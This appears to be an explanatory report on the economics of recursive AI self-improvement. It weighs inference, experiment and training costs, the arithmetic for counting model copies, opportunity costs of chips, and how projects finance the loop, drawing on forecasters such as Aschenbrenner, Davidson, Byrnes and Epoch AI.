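# Whether AI that matches human AI researchers would make self-improvement cheap

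## What the question asks and which costs it concerns

Recursive self-improvement usually refers to a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research that produces better AI systems, which then do more or better research. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He did not discuss its cost in that passage.

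Suppose a project, whether a company, a government programme or a smaller group, has built an AI system that does AI research about as well as a typical human researcher. The dispute is over how much more the project must spend for the system to improve itself. Some forecasters say almost nothing, because building the system was the expensive part and copying it is trivial. Others reply that every copy needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas, and that somebody must then train a better model before most of those ideas are worth anything. If the second group is right, only a few projects would find the result worth the price or could raise the money.

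The threshold in this question is the ability of a typical human AI researcher. Above it, the self-improvement loop supposedly starts or becomes cheap, though researchers dispute whether progress has any such sharp threshold. This level is far lower than I. J. Good's, which requires a machine to outdo every human at every kind of thinking.

### How one model becomes many researchers

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers begin with random weights, run text and other data through the model, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Then they train it further on tasks that a program or a person can grade, such as coding problems. Training compute is the computation they use to produce the model. The largest models need many thousands of specialised chips running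 for weeks or months.

Training a model produces a file. To use the model, an operator loads the file onto chips and runs it to generate output, and the computation this takes is called inference compute. Loading the same file onto more chips creates another copy with the same abilities, whereas each new human researcher needs some twenty years of education. A project pays for a model's training once, however many copies it runs, but pays for inference for every hour each copy runs.

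Research done by AI is better measured in researcher-equivalents than in copies. One researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that produces as much AI research as one human researcher does in the same time. Counting copies can mislead because a copy that works fast and around the clock may do the work of several people, while one that keeps getting stuck may do a small part of one person's.

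*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides AI research between two jobs. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and assemble datasets. A typical project might start from a hunch that a model would learn more from the same data in a different order. Someone writes the code, trains a few small models with and without the change, compares them, and tries again at a larger scale if the change helps, though most hunches fail at some stage.

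The ones that succeed raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much AI performance a given amount of computation produces. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

### Four bills

Using AI to improve AI involves four costs, and people who disagree about the total are sometimes counting different ones.

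The largest cost may be that of building the first AI model to match a typical human researcher. It includes the chips, salaries, data and failed attempts that came before that model, as well as the model's own training. A project that has already spent this money cannot recover it, so the cost is irrelevant to whether the project should continue. Any other project would still have to pay to reach that level. Forecasters who call the self-improvement loop nearly free deliberately exclude this cost, because their claim covers only what happens after such a model exists.

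The next cost is the inference compute needed to run the automated researchers. A project that already owns its chips may need little new cash for this, but a chip running an automated researcher cannot serve a paying customer at the same time. The chips' opportunity cost is what they would have earned in their best other use, and it can be most of the total cost for a company that has too few chips to meet customer demand. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research. The level is therefore unknown, but they quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

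Researchers, human or automated, also need experiment compute, the computation used to test ideas before they enter a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experimental runs, meaning training that did not directly shape the weights of a public product. Final training runs took the other 10 percent. Replacing salaried researchers with AI would save their salaries, which Epoch AI has put at around a third of the cost of training models, but it would not directly reduce the cost of experiments. A thousand extra researchers who all wait for the same chips will not get a thousand times as much done. One of the main disagreements between the two camps is how far good judgement can make up for scarce chips.

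Training the successor is another cost. Some discoveries, such as faster code for running the model or better tools for it to use, can help the existing copies the same day. A new architecture or a new mix of training data helps only after the project has trained a model with it, which for a frontier model takes a large training run. Higher algorithmic efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given level of ability, but the project aims for a higher level in each round of the self-improvement loop, which raises the cost.

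Developing AI that matches human researchers is a one-time cost, but running the AI researchers, running their experiments and training successors cost money in every round of self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues model these inputs separately for a related reason. If two inputs are strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other, a shortage of one holds back progress however plentiful the other becomes. They also name data as a possible shortage. This report counts the cost of data as part of the cost of training a successor.

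Some definitions of the capability threshold include cost. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as AI's ability to autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers "at an equal cost". An AI that matched a typical researcher at fifty times the cost would fail this test despite its ability. Using this definition means assuming an answer to part of the question about running costs, so it is better to define the threshold by ability alone.

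### Three meanings of "cheap"

Even once the costs are specified, "cheap" can mean three things. Self-improvement may be cheap compared with what an AI project has already spent, cheap enough in absolute terms for an ordinary company or university to afford, or cheap relative to the profit or power the project expects to gain from it.

Whether the self-improvement loop is cheap depends on what its cost is compared with, as some invented figures show. A project has spent $40 billion on building AI that matches human researchers, and a year of the loop, including researchers, experiments and a successor, would cost another $4 billion. That is a tenth of the earlier outlay, so the project's managers could fairly call it a modest extension. A start-up with $50 million could not afford it. Whether the loop is a good investment depends on the expected return. If the backers see a one-in-five chance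 of a $100 billion profit, the expected gain is $20 billion, well above the cost. If they think rivals would copy the results within months and reduce that profit to $10 billion, the expected gain at the same odds is $2 billion, which is half the cost.

For this imaginary project, a forecaster would therefore be right to say that the self-improvement loop adds little to the cost of developing the AI, and a sceptic would be right to say that hardly anyone could afford it. Agreeing on what "cheap" means would not settle the argument, because the real figures are also in doubt. The forecaster would be wrong by any reasonable standard of "little extra" if the loop cost $400 billion a year, and the sceptic would be wrong if it cost $4 million.

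Good made two of these comparisons in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), three years before his famous passage. He supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby "at many times the expense", and then reach the level of a baby Newton with a further "small percentage increase in cost". They would teach this last machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The small percentage compares the added cost with the money already spent. Good also judged the whole undertaking "cheap at the price", which compares its cost with the prize. He did not think the sum itself was small, since he went on to explain why his estimate was so high.

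The prize is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, partly because an AI that excels at AI research might not excel at much else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and they show that the narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones. At the Georgetown workshop, some participants found it self-evident that an AI highly capable at AI research would do well at many other tasks, while others expected each new field to need its own costly data collection. Investors who agree with the second group have reason to expect a smaller or later return, even if the self-improvement loop works well.

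### Feedback, acceleration and rival definitions

AI systems already do some of the work of AI research. Toner and colleagues report that, at the 2025 workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reported an OpenAI employee's account that by September 2026 the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments and people directing them. In November, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a similar division of work. According to its *Technical primer*, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects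 they propose and test ideas, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition. It means that progress keeps speeding up through the feedback loop alone, with no growth in hardware or human staff. Some writers call this a software intelligence explosion. Feedback can easily be too weak to produce it. Suppose one generation of AI makes research 20 percent faster, the resulting model adds another 5 percent, and the next adds 1 percent. Each generation helps build the next, but the gains shrink towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They argue that it need not if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input limits the loop. By their rough calculation, the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration,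 though it appears to be strengthening.

Toner and colleagues describe several scenarios, all of which involve feedback. AI might take over more and more of the work and multiply productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. It might take over just as much of the work, but progress could stall because a given amount of research no longer yields enough improvement to drive the next round. Automation might speed up coding and experiments while the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress. Or research might keep requiring new kinds of human contribution, so that people stay central even if the pace is very fast.

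Writers have used "recursive self-improvement" for several of these situations. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) traces the vocabulary from Good onward and finds that most of the terms never caught on beyond the publication that coined them. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill also sorted the main uses in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, use the phrase whenever a model's abilities feed back into improving models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic require the growth to be fully autonomous, and AISI also connects the term with full automation, meaning no human intervention is needed.

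Recursive self-improvement is under way in Karpathy's sense but not in AISI's, because people still choose the direction. Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, because a process with no humans in it can slow down as improvements get harder. Whitfill and Cunningham do not use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, and instead ask whether feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. That condition excludes the familiar case in which a company pays for acceleration by using revenue from better models to buy more chips.

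*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a "recursive gain" directly in terms of cost. A system produces one when it helps build a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less work, or for which the same resources buy a bigger improvement. The paper uses "recursive self-improvement" only for gains that continue along a whole sequence of systems. It also points out that improvements can require more and more work even while progress accelerates in calendar time. If the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last one, and the project now has four times as many researcher-equivalents, the doubling takes half as long but costs twice as much at an unchanged price per researcher-equivalent. Even when progress accelerates, each improvement gets cheaper only if the price of research falls faster than the amount of research needed rises.

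## The case that the loop comes almost free

The argument that self-improvement costs almost nothing extra starts with the hardware. When a project finishes training a large model, it still has the chips it used, and those chips can run the model. So anyone who could afford to produce an AI at the level of a typical researcher could run a great many copies at once without raising new money. A company that plans to sell the model's services will also have arranged to run it on a large scale.

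The copies also have advantages over new employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, lists several in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. A project can teach one copy its code and methods and then replicate it, whereas it would have to train each human hire separately. The copies work day and night. They could read every machine-learning paper ever written and learn from one another's experiments. AI research also happens entirely on computers, so automating it does not have to wait for robots or laboratory equipment.

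Each gain in efficiency then lowers the cost of running the AI researchers that found it. If they discover how to run their model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies, often without retraining. A September 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, though cheaper chips probably account for part of the drop.

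Some people who hold this view care more about how fast each copy works than about how many there are. Extra researchers help only where work can be done in parallel, and a proof or a large program often proceeds in steps that each depend on the last. Fifty researchers at ordinary speed may then finish hardly sooner than one, while a single researcher who thinks fifty times faster finishes in a fiftieth of the time. Speed also offers an answer to the worry that ideas get harder to find. Suppose that theory will advance much less between 2100 and 2110 than between 2030 and 2040. AI researchers who, starting in 2030, did eighty years of work in one year would still reach the theory of 2110 by 2031.

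One reply is that research may have diminishing returns, as computer chess does. Chess programs gain a roughly fixed amount of playing strength each time their computing time doubles, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much added time as the one before. Another reply is that an experiment that needs the chips for a week takes a week, however fast the researcher can think.

### Counting the copies

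A short calculation gives the number of copies of the model that the training chips could run. Suppose the model has N parameters, or weights, and trains on D tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of a word. Producing one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because the chips must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about another 4N operations. The whole training run therefore takes about 6ND operations.

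If the run lasted T seconds, the chips performed 6ND/T operations a second. A copy that writes s tokens a second needs 2N × s operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives the number of copies:

copies = (6ND / T) ÷ (2N × s) = 3D / (T × s)

A bigger model takes more chips to run, but training it on the same text in the same time also took proportionally more chips, so the size of the model cancels out.

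This estimate assumes 30 trillion tokens of text, roughly the size of a large public collection of web pages with the duplicates removed, and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that compares several such estimates, gives 100 days as a common duration and reports that no frontier run had lasted more than 180 days. If each copy writes ten tokens a second, about 450 words a minute, it writes 86.4 million tokens in 100 days. Dividing three times 30 trillion by 86.4 million gives about one million copies.

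That is too generous, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model. In training, a chip can process a long stretch of known text at once. In generation, the model must finish each token before starting the next, and the chip must fetch the weights from memory again for every token, which leaves much of its arithmetic hardware idle. Operators recover some of the loss by serving many copies together. Assuming a tenfold loss leaves about 100,000 copies, though the real loss depends on the chip and the task.

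The formula also gives the chip time a smaller team would need. After the tenfold cut, running all 100,000 copies for 100 days uses as much chip time as the training run did, so running a thousand would use 1 percent as much. Aschenbrenner guessed in 2024 that about a thousand people across the leading companies did most of the work on frontier algorithms. If the chip time for the training run cost $1 billion, a project could run a thousand copies for 100 days for about $10 million. If each copy did one researcher's work, labour would be close to free for a project of that size.

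Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had made a similar calculation for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. As *Counting AGIs* reconstructs it, he started from a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which implies chips capable of 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. He estimated that the model had about 500 billion parameters, so generating each token took a trillion operations. With no deduction for inefficient generation, the chips could produce three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. The formula above gives the same answer if GPT-4 was trained on ten trillion tokens, which matches Davidson's assumption of twenty tokens per parameter.

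Davidson expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each new generation of models, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, because he assumed each would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Only the extra data raises the number, because a project that trains on ten times as much text in the same number of days needs chips that can run ten times as many copies, whatever the model's size.

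The formula leaves out the computation a research agent needs to read code, logs and papers. It also leaves out the chip memory occupied by the text each copy has in view, and memory can run out before arithmetic capacity does. Jason Li of Epoch AI therefore based an October 2026 estimate on the supply of memory. He calculated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents running at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. These figures cover the whole world's supply. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* shows that much of that supply is outside the top laboratories, so no single project could run all of these agents.

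The formula also assigns every training chip to running copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that a project cannot improve its AI this way, because it would have no chips left to train the next one. The objection is fair if all 100,000 copies run, but weak if only a thousand do, since most of the chips would then be free for training. Companies also have chips beyond those they train on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 for research and training, and the rest to serve its products. OpenAI could move chips from customers to research, at the cost of lost sales.

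### A hundred million researchers

The formula's largest omission is a conversion from copies to researcher-equivalents, which the argument depends on. Aschenbrenner tried to supply one in June 2024, when he forecast that by 2027 there would be enough chips to run perhaps 100 million researcher-equivalents. He assumed a fleet equal to tens of millions of A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, at a cost of about a dollar an hour each. OpenAI charged three cents per thousand tokens from GPT-4 Turbo at the time, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, and the fleet could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He supposed that a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the fleet could match the thinking of about 170 million people. He rounded this to 200 million and then halved it, to keep half the chips for experiments.

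This calculation uses OpenAI's price as a measure of what a chip can produce. It assumes that a frontier model in 2027 will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did, because efficiency gains will offset the models' greater size. It also assumes that a token of the AI's reasoning is worth as much as a token of a human researcher's. The human rate of 100 tokens a minute is a rough guess too. It comes to less than two tokens a second, so the same output equals the work of six times as many people as AI copies writing ten tokens a second. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the exact numbers don't matter that much" and offered the total to show what was plausible.

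A project could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that one copy running k² times faster can replace k³ copies. With k equal to five, one copy working 25 times as fast would replace 125 copies. Total output would fall to a fifth, but this may be worthwhile if the work must be done in sequence. On this basis, Aschenbrenner suggests that a project could run about a million researchers at around 100 times human speed.

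He expected roughly a million times more research effort to speed up algorithmic progress only about tenfold, so that a decade's advances would arrive within a year. Most of the extra effort would be wasted, mainly because experiments need chips, and the number of chips would not grow with the number of researchers. The forecast can therefore tolerate large errors in the headcount. Even one million researcher-equivalents, rather than 100 million, would be several thousand times the few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory that he used for comparison.

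The hardware Aschenbrenner assumed is arriving roughly on schedule. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, a newer Nvidia chip, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. That was probably the most of any AI laboratory, though Google DeepMind was close. An H100 does about three times the arithmetic of an A100, so OpenAI had the equivalent of about 5 million A100s. Its capacity had quadrupled in each of the previous two years, and it has committed to spending about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025. If capacity only tripled each year, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 16 million A100s at the end of 2026 and 47 million a year later, which is within the tens of millions Aschenbrenner assumed. Counting arithmetic alone may understate the growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of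 AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

His method, applied to OpenAI's computing power in December 2025, gives about 15 million researcher-equivalents with half the chips held back. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimated about 7 million by comparing the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day with the number a human worker does. That estimate covered only tasks that AI could already do. OpenAI did not gain the research output of 7 or 15 million people in 2025, because its models could not do a researcher's whole job. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its own capabilities index, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. Those tasks are not frontier AI research, but the results illustrate that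 the number of chips determines only how many AI researchers a project could run once it has a suitable model.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, treats the difference between copies and researchers more carefully. It starts from the same comparison between the computing power needed to train a model and to run it. Eth and Davidson estimated that in March 2025, the chips that trained a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that within a few years the number of copies would reach many millions. They expected that by the time AI could do every task in AI research, its total output would probably match that of millions of top human researchers. By comparison, they estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands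 of people worldwide do research on AI software, most of them not on the most advanced systems.

Eth and Davidson then consider how this could be wrong. Models that reason at length do better the more computation they spend on a problem, so the first AI to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They reply that this would not last, because the efficiency of running AI models doubles about every six months. At that pace, a thousandfold handicap would disappear after ten doublings, or five years. At the 13-fold yearly fall in cost that Emberson and Roodman measured, it would take a little under three years. Eth and Davidson expect it to go faster because AI will already be speeding up research by then. That is plausible, but the loop could still start out expensive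 and become cheap only after several years of progress.

Forecasters also disagree about how fast a person thinks. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. That implies a person thinks at ten words a second, about eight times the rate Aschenbrenner uses. In this forecast the copies use only 6 percent of the company's computing power, while research experiments use 35 percent. Even forecasters who expect very cheap AI labour can expect the research as a whole to use a lot of hardware.

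The argument that the loop is nearly free requires that a project already has the chips and that a copy of the AI can do a researcher's work without an enormous amount of thinking. More research labour must also keep producing progress while experiment compute stays fixed, and the project must be able to use its discoveries without paying for too many full-scale training runs. Aschenbrenner expects a handful of large runs during the decisive year, and suggests giving up one of five tenfold efficiency gains to finish a run in days instead of months. For progress to keep accelerating without more hardware, the returns to research must also be high enough, and Eth and Davidson estimate that they probably are. Even if all these conditions hold, the loop could still cost far more than a university can afford.

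### Cheap for anyone

A large project could make self-improvement cheaper for others if its AI researchers found much more efficient ways to build and run AI and the methods spread. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built on the same principles as the brain might work, goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks a small group with a few chips could bring about "foom", slang for a very sudden leap in AI ability, and that the leap might not need a feedback loop.

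Byrnes does not expect large language models, which all the estimates above concern, ever to reach superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as figuring things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He expects somebody to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, with what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar structure, and the plan for the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. Humans invented farming, science and rockets using this same basic design, without modification, although evolution had not prepared it for any of them. Byrnes infers that a compact and very general learning algorithm exists, though nobody yet knows how it works.

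He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run such an AI at human level and human speed, and also to train it from scratch. Training might take a couple of weeks and use a thousandth or less of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could probably build a superintelligence once the method is known. The guess depends on his view of which computations the brain performs, and it is much less certain than the arithmetic for existing models, because the computation used to train and run them can be measured.

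Byrnes also expects little research to remain once the new kind of AI first does something impressive. He estimates that getting from there to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of work, which a team of fifteen could finish within two years. He notes that the AI 2027 scenario envisions millions of person-years for the same gap. The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models acquire human knowledge quickly by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks it is hard for them to go much further. An AI that had to work everything out for itself would take a long time to become useful, but he sees no reason why it should stop at the human level. He compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better took very little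 more.

Self-improvement plays only a small part in this account. Byrnes argues that an AI excellent at AI research would speed things up, but that most of the important progress would already have happened by then. He assumes that the remaining progress is easy, so his argument does not need the enormous automated workforce that Aschenbrenner's forecast requires because it assumes further progress is hard. Nor does it depend on how many copies a data centre can run or on whether each round of the loop produces enough progress to sustain the next.

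This case depends on the algorithm existing and on somebody finding it. One objection is that with so much money at stake, somebody would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields, but points to inventions that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. Another objection is that developers could make up for the weaknesses of early versions with more chips, speed or copies, so progress would be gradual and visible. He answers that gradual progress requires an obstacle that takes a long time to remove, and he cannot see what it would be. Inefficiency could be such an obstacle. The first versions might need a thousand times the computation that a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap could take years. Large projects would then have a long head start even with the new kind of AI.

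Events since 2025 have weakened one of Byrnes's supporting predictions. He expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, and never to become autonomous researchers. Yet Scribner reported that they already run experiments under human direction at OpenAI. That makes it more likely that language models will reach the level of a typical researcher before a rival approach does. The cortex may still have a simple algorithm, but Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years leaves out the search for it, on which researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars.

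## The case that it stays expensive for most projects

Nobody has yet found the learning algorithm that Byrnes describes, so a project that wants automated researchers soon has to get them from language models, which run on large numbers of expensive chips. Even if most of the arithmetic about copies is right, the self-improvement loop may still be too expensive for nearly everyone. Using chips that a project already has means giving up the money it could make by selling their time to customers. A project should also compare the full cost with its own chance of winning the prize, which is small for most projects.

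This case combines points from three people, none of whom sets out the whole of it. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains why chip time should get more expensive as AI improves. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why better AI researchers give a laboratory a reason to buy more chip time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted in 2022 that the strongest AI would come from projects with very large budgets. Comparing a project's cost with its odds of success is ordinary investment arithmetic. Todd is not sceptical about the self-improvement loop, and in spring 2026 he thought current trends would probably lead to an intelligence explosion within three or four years.

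### What the chips could earn instead

Suppose a company pays $2 an hour for a chip under a long lease, and customers would pay $10 for what the chip can produce in that hour. If the company gives the chip to an automated researcher, its accounts still show a $2 expense, but it loses $10 in sales. This opportunity cost would be the same if the company had bought the chip years ago.

The gap between the two figures could widen as AI gets better. Todd argues that the price of chip time should move towards the value of the work one more AI worker could do. He put the rent of one H100 at about $2 an hour and estimated that the chip could run about ten workers as capable as GPT-5. If an AI could do any remote job, its work might be worth about $50 an hour, a typical white-collar wage in the United States. Todd thinks chip prices could rise towards that level. He doubts that adding AI workers would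 quickly push down the value of their work, because the world's AI chips could run only about 100 million of them.

Chip rents had been falling by about 30 percent a year, but in early 2026 they rose by about 30 percent in four months. Todd could not tell whether the rise was temporary or the start of a trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes, since both were buying computing power as fast as they could.

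If the rental price rose from $2 to $50 an hour, the costs in the case for cheap self-improvement would rise 25-fold. Running a thousand copies for 100 days would cost about $250 million instead of $10 million, and the $1 billion training run would cost $25 billion. A company with a long lease at the old price would pay no more in cash, but a newcomer would have to pay the new price. The advance that makes automated researchers possible could therefore make it harder for later projects to follow.

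More efficient software would lower the cost of an AI researcher only once AI workers became so plentiful that customers would pay little for another one. If a chip can run twenty workers instead of ten, and customers will pay as much for each, an hour of that chip is worth twice as much. Each AI researcher therefore still costs the company whatever the same AI would have earned elsewhere. The philosopher Toby Ord has separately questioned whether the computation that AI agents need is cheap even at today's prices.

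Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed some of its revenue and costs in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the computing bill went on serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent under $3 billion on computing for customers and took in over five dollars of revenue for each of those dollars.

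If Anthropic could have sold time on its research chips at the same rate, each dollar of research computing would have cost it more than five dollars in lost sales. The true figure must be lower, because Anthropic would have had to cut its prices to find so many more customers, and because cloud companies serve some Claude users on chips that may not appear in Anthropic's bill. But the research could still have cost Anthropic much more than its accounts show.

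Anthropic also disclosed the value of its internal use of Claude at customer prices. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and in April it passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, notes that Anthropic does not pay itself retail prices, so the figure is not its internal cost. However, the retail price is a reasonable upper estimate of the opportunity cost. By that measure, Anthropic's AI labour already costs more than its human labour does in cash, although not all of the internal use is AI research.

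Better researchers also make chips more valuable inside the laboratory. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. If AI makes labour four times as productive while the number of chips stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. An additional chip also adds about 2.1 times as much progress as before. Under this formula, a laboratory that already had as many chips as it wanted would now buy more until it had four times as many. Cheap AI labour could therefore increase a project's total spending.

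The opportunity-cost argument depends on the AI being useful for something besides AI research. If it had only the narrow capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues describe, giving it chips would cost a project only what older models could have earned on them, though the payoff would probably be smaller too.

### The cost against a project's own chance

In a made-up example, the loop costs $50 billion and the first project to get through it wins $1 trillion. A leader with a 30 percent chance has expected winnings of $300 billion, six times the cost, so it goes ahead. A follower with a 2 percent chance has expected winnings of $20 billion, less than half the cost, so it stays out. The prize is twenty times the cost for both projects, but the follower's chance of winning it is too small to justify entering. If the cost fell to $10 billion, the follower would enter too.

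A project expects to profit when its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize is greater than its cost. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, the project needs a chance above 5 percent when the self-improvement loop costs $50 billion, and above 1 percent when it costs $10 billion.

This also limits the number of projects. If only one can win, their chances cannot add up to more than 100 percent, so fewer than twenty projects could each have a chance above 5 percent. If the leader had a 30 percent chance, fewer than fourteen others could. At a cost of $10 billion, the limit on the total rises to just under a hundred. A project can win only if the loop works at all, so doubts about that reduce the expected gain for leaders and followers alike.

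The example assumes that a losing project gets nothing. In practice, a company that comes second may still have a good model to sell. Suppose the follower could earn $40 billion that way. With a 2 percent chance of $1 trillion and a 98 percent chance of $40 billion, its expected payoff would be about $59 billion, so it would enter even at a cost of $50 billion. Christiano's view of AI progress makes such earnings more likely, because he expects companies to share and copy improvements made by AI much as they do with ordinary research. But copying would also reduce what the winner gets.

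A leader may have a further reason to pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making "closing the loop", his phrase for recursive self-improvement, the core of Anthropic's business plan. He says Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. A company that believes this has to count both what it might gain and the business it would lose by staying out, while a follower with no customers has no such business to lose.

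### Paying before the prize arrives

A project with a good expected return still can't go ahead unless it can raise the money. Suppose it borrows the full cost of the loop and can repay only if it wins. A lender who recovers nothing from a failed project breaks even when the chance of repayment multiplied by (1 + interest rate) equals one. The break-even interest rate is therefore 233 percent for the leader, with a 30 percent chance of winning, and 4,900 percent for the follower, with a 2 percent chance. Shareholders can accept a low chance of success because they own part of the gains, but a lender gets only the interest and so wants some other assurance of repayment.

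Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes that assurance in Anthropic's case. In November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan, and investors arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

About $34.5 billion of the debt is for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans, and the lenders have a claim on the equipment if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits when customers install more TPUs, guarantees most of the repayment on $30 billion of the total. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres, and Google has promised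 to cover part of the losses if the tenant stops paying rent.

Some investors did lend without Broadcom's guarantee, but only $4.5 billion, and they charged 8.5 percent. The largest guaranteed portion of the debt pays 5.75 percent. The guarantee explains only part of this 2.75-point difference, because the guaranteed lenders also get their money back first. Even the higher rate is far too low for a loan whose repayment depends on winning a race. The lenders were counting on Anthropic's ordinary business, the resale value of the chips and the credit of larger companies. A follower with few customers and no supplier willing to guarantee its debt could offer lenders much less.

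Shareholders can fund bigger risks. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion. Investors were willing to fund that operating loss of almost $21 billion, but OpenAI already had one of the world's most popular AI products and rapidly growing sales.

Even the leading AI companies can raise only so much money. Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. So far OpenAI has quadrupled its computing power each year partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once the leading companies have most of those chips, growth at that rate would require investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed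 up economic growth dramatically.

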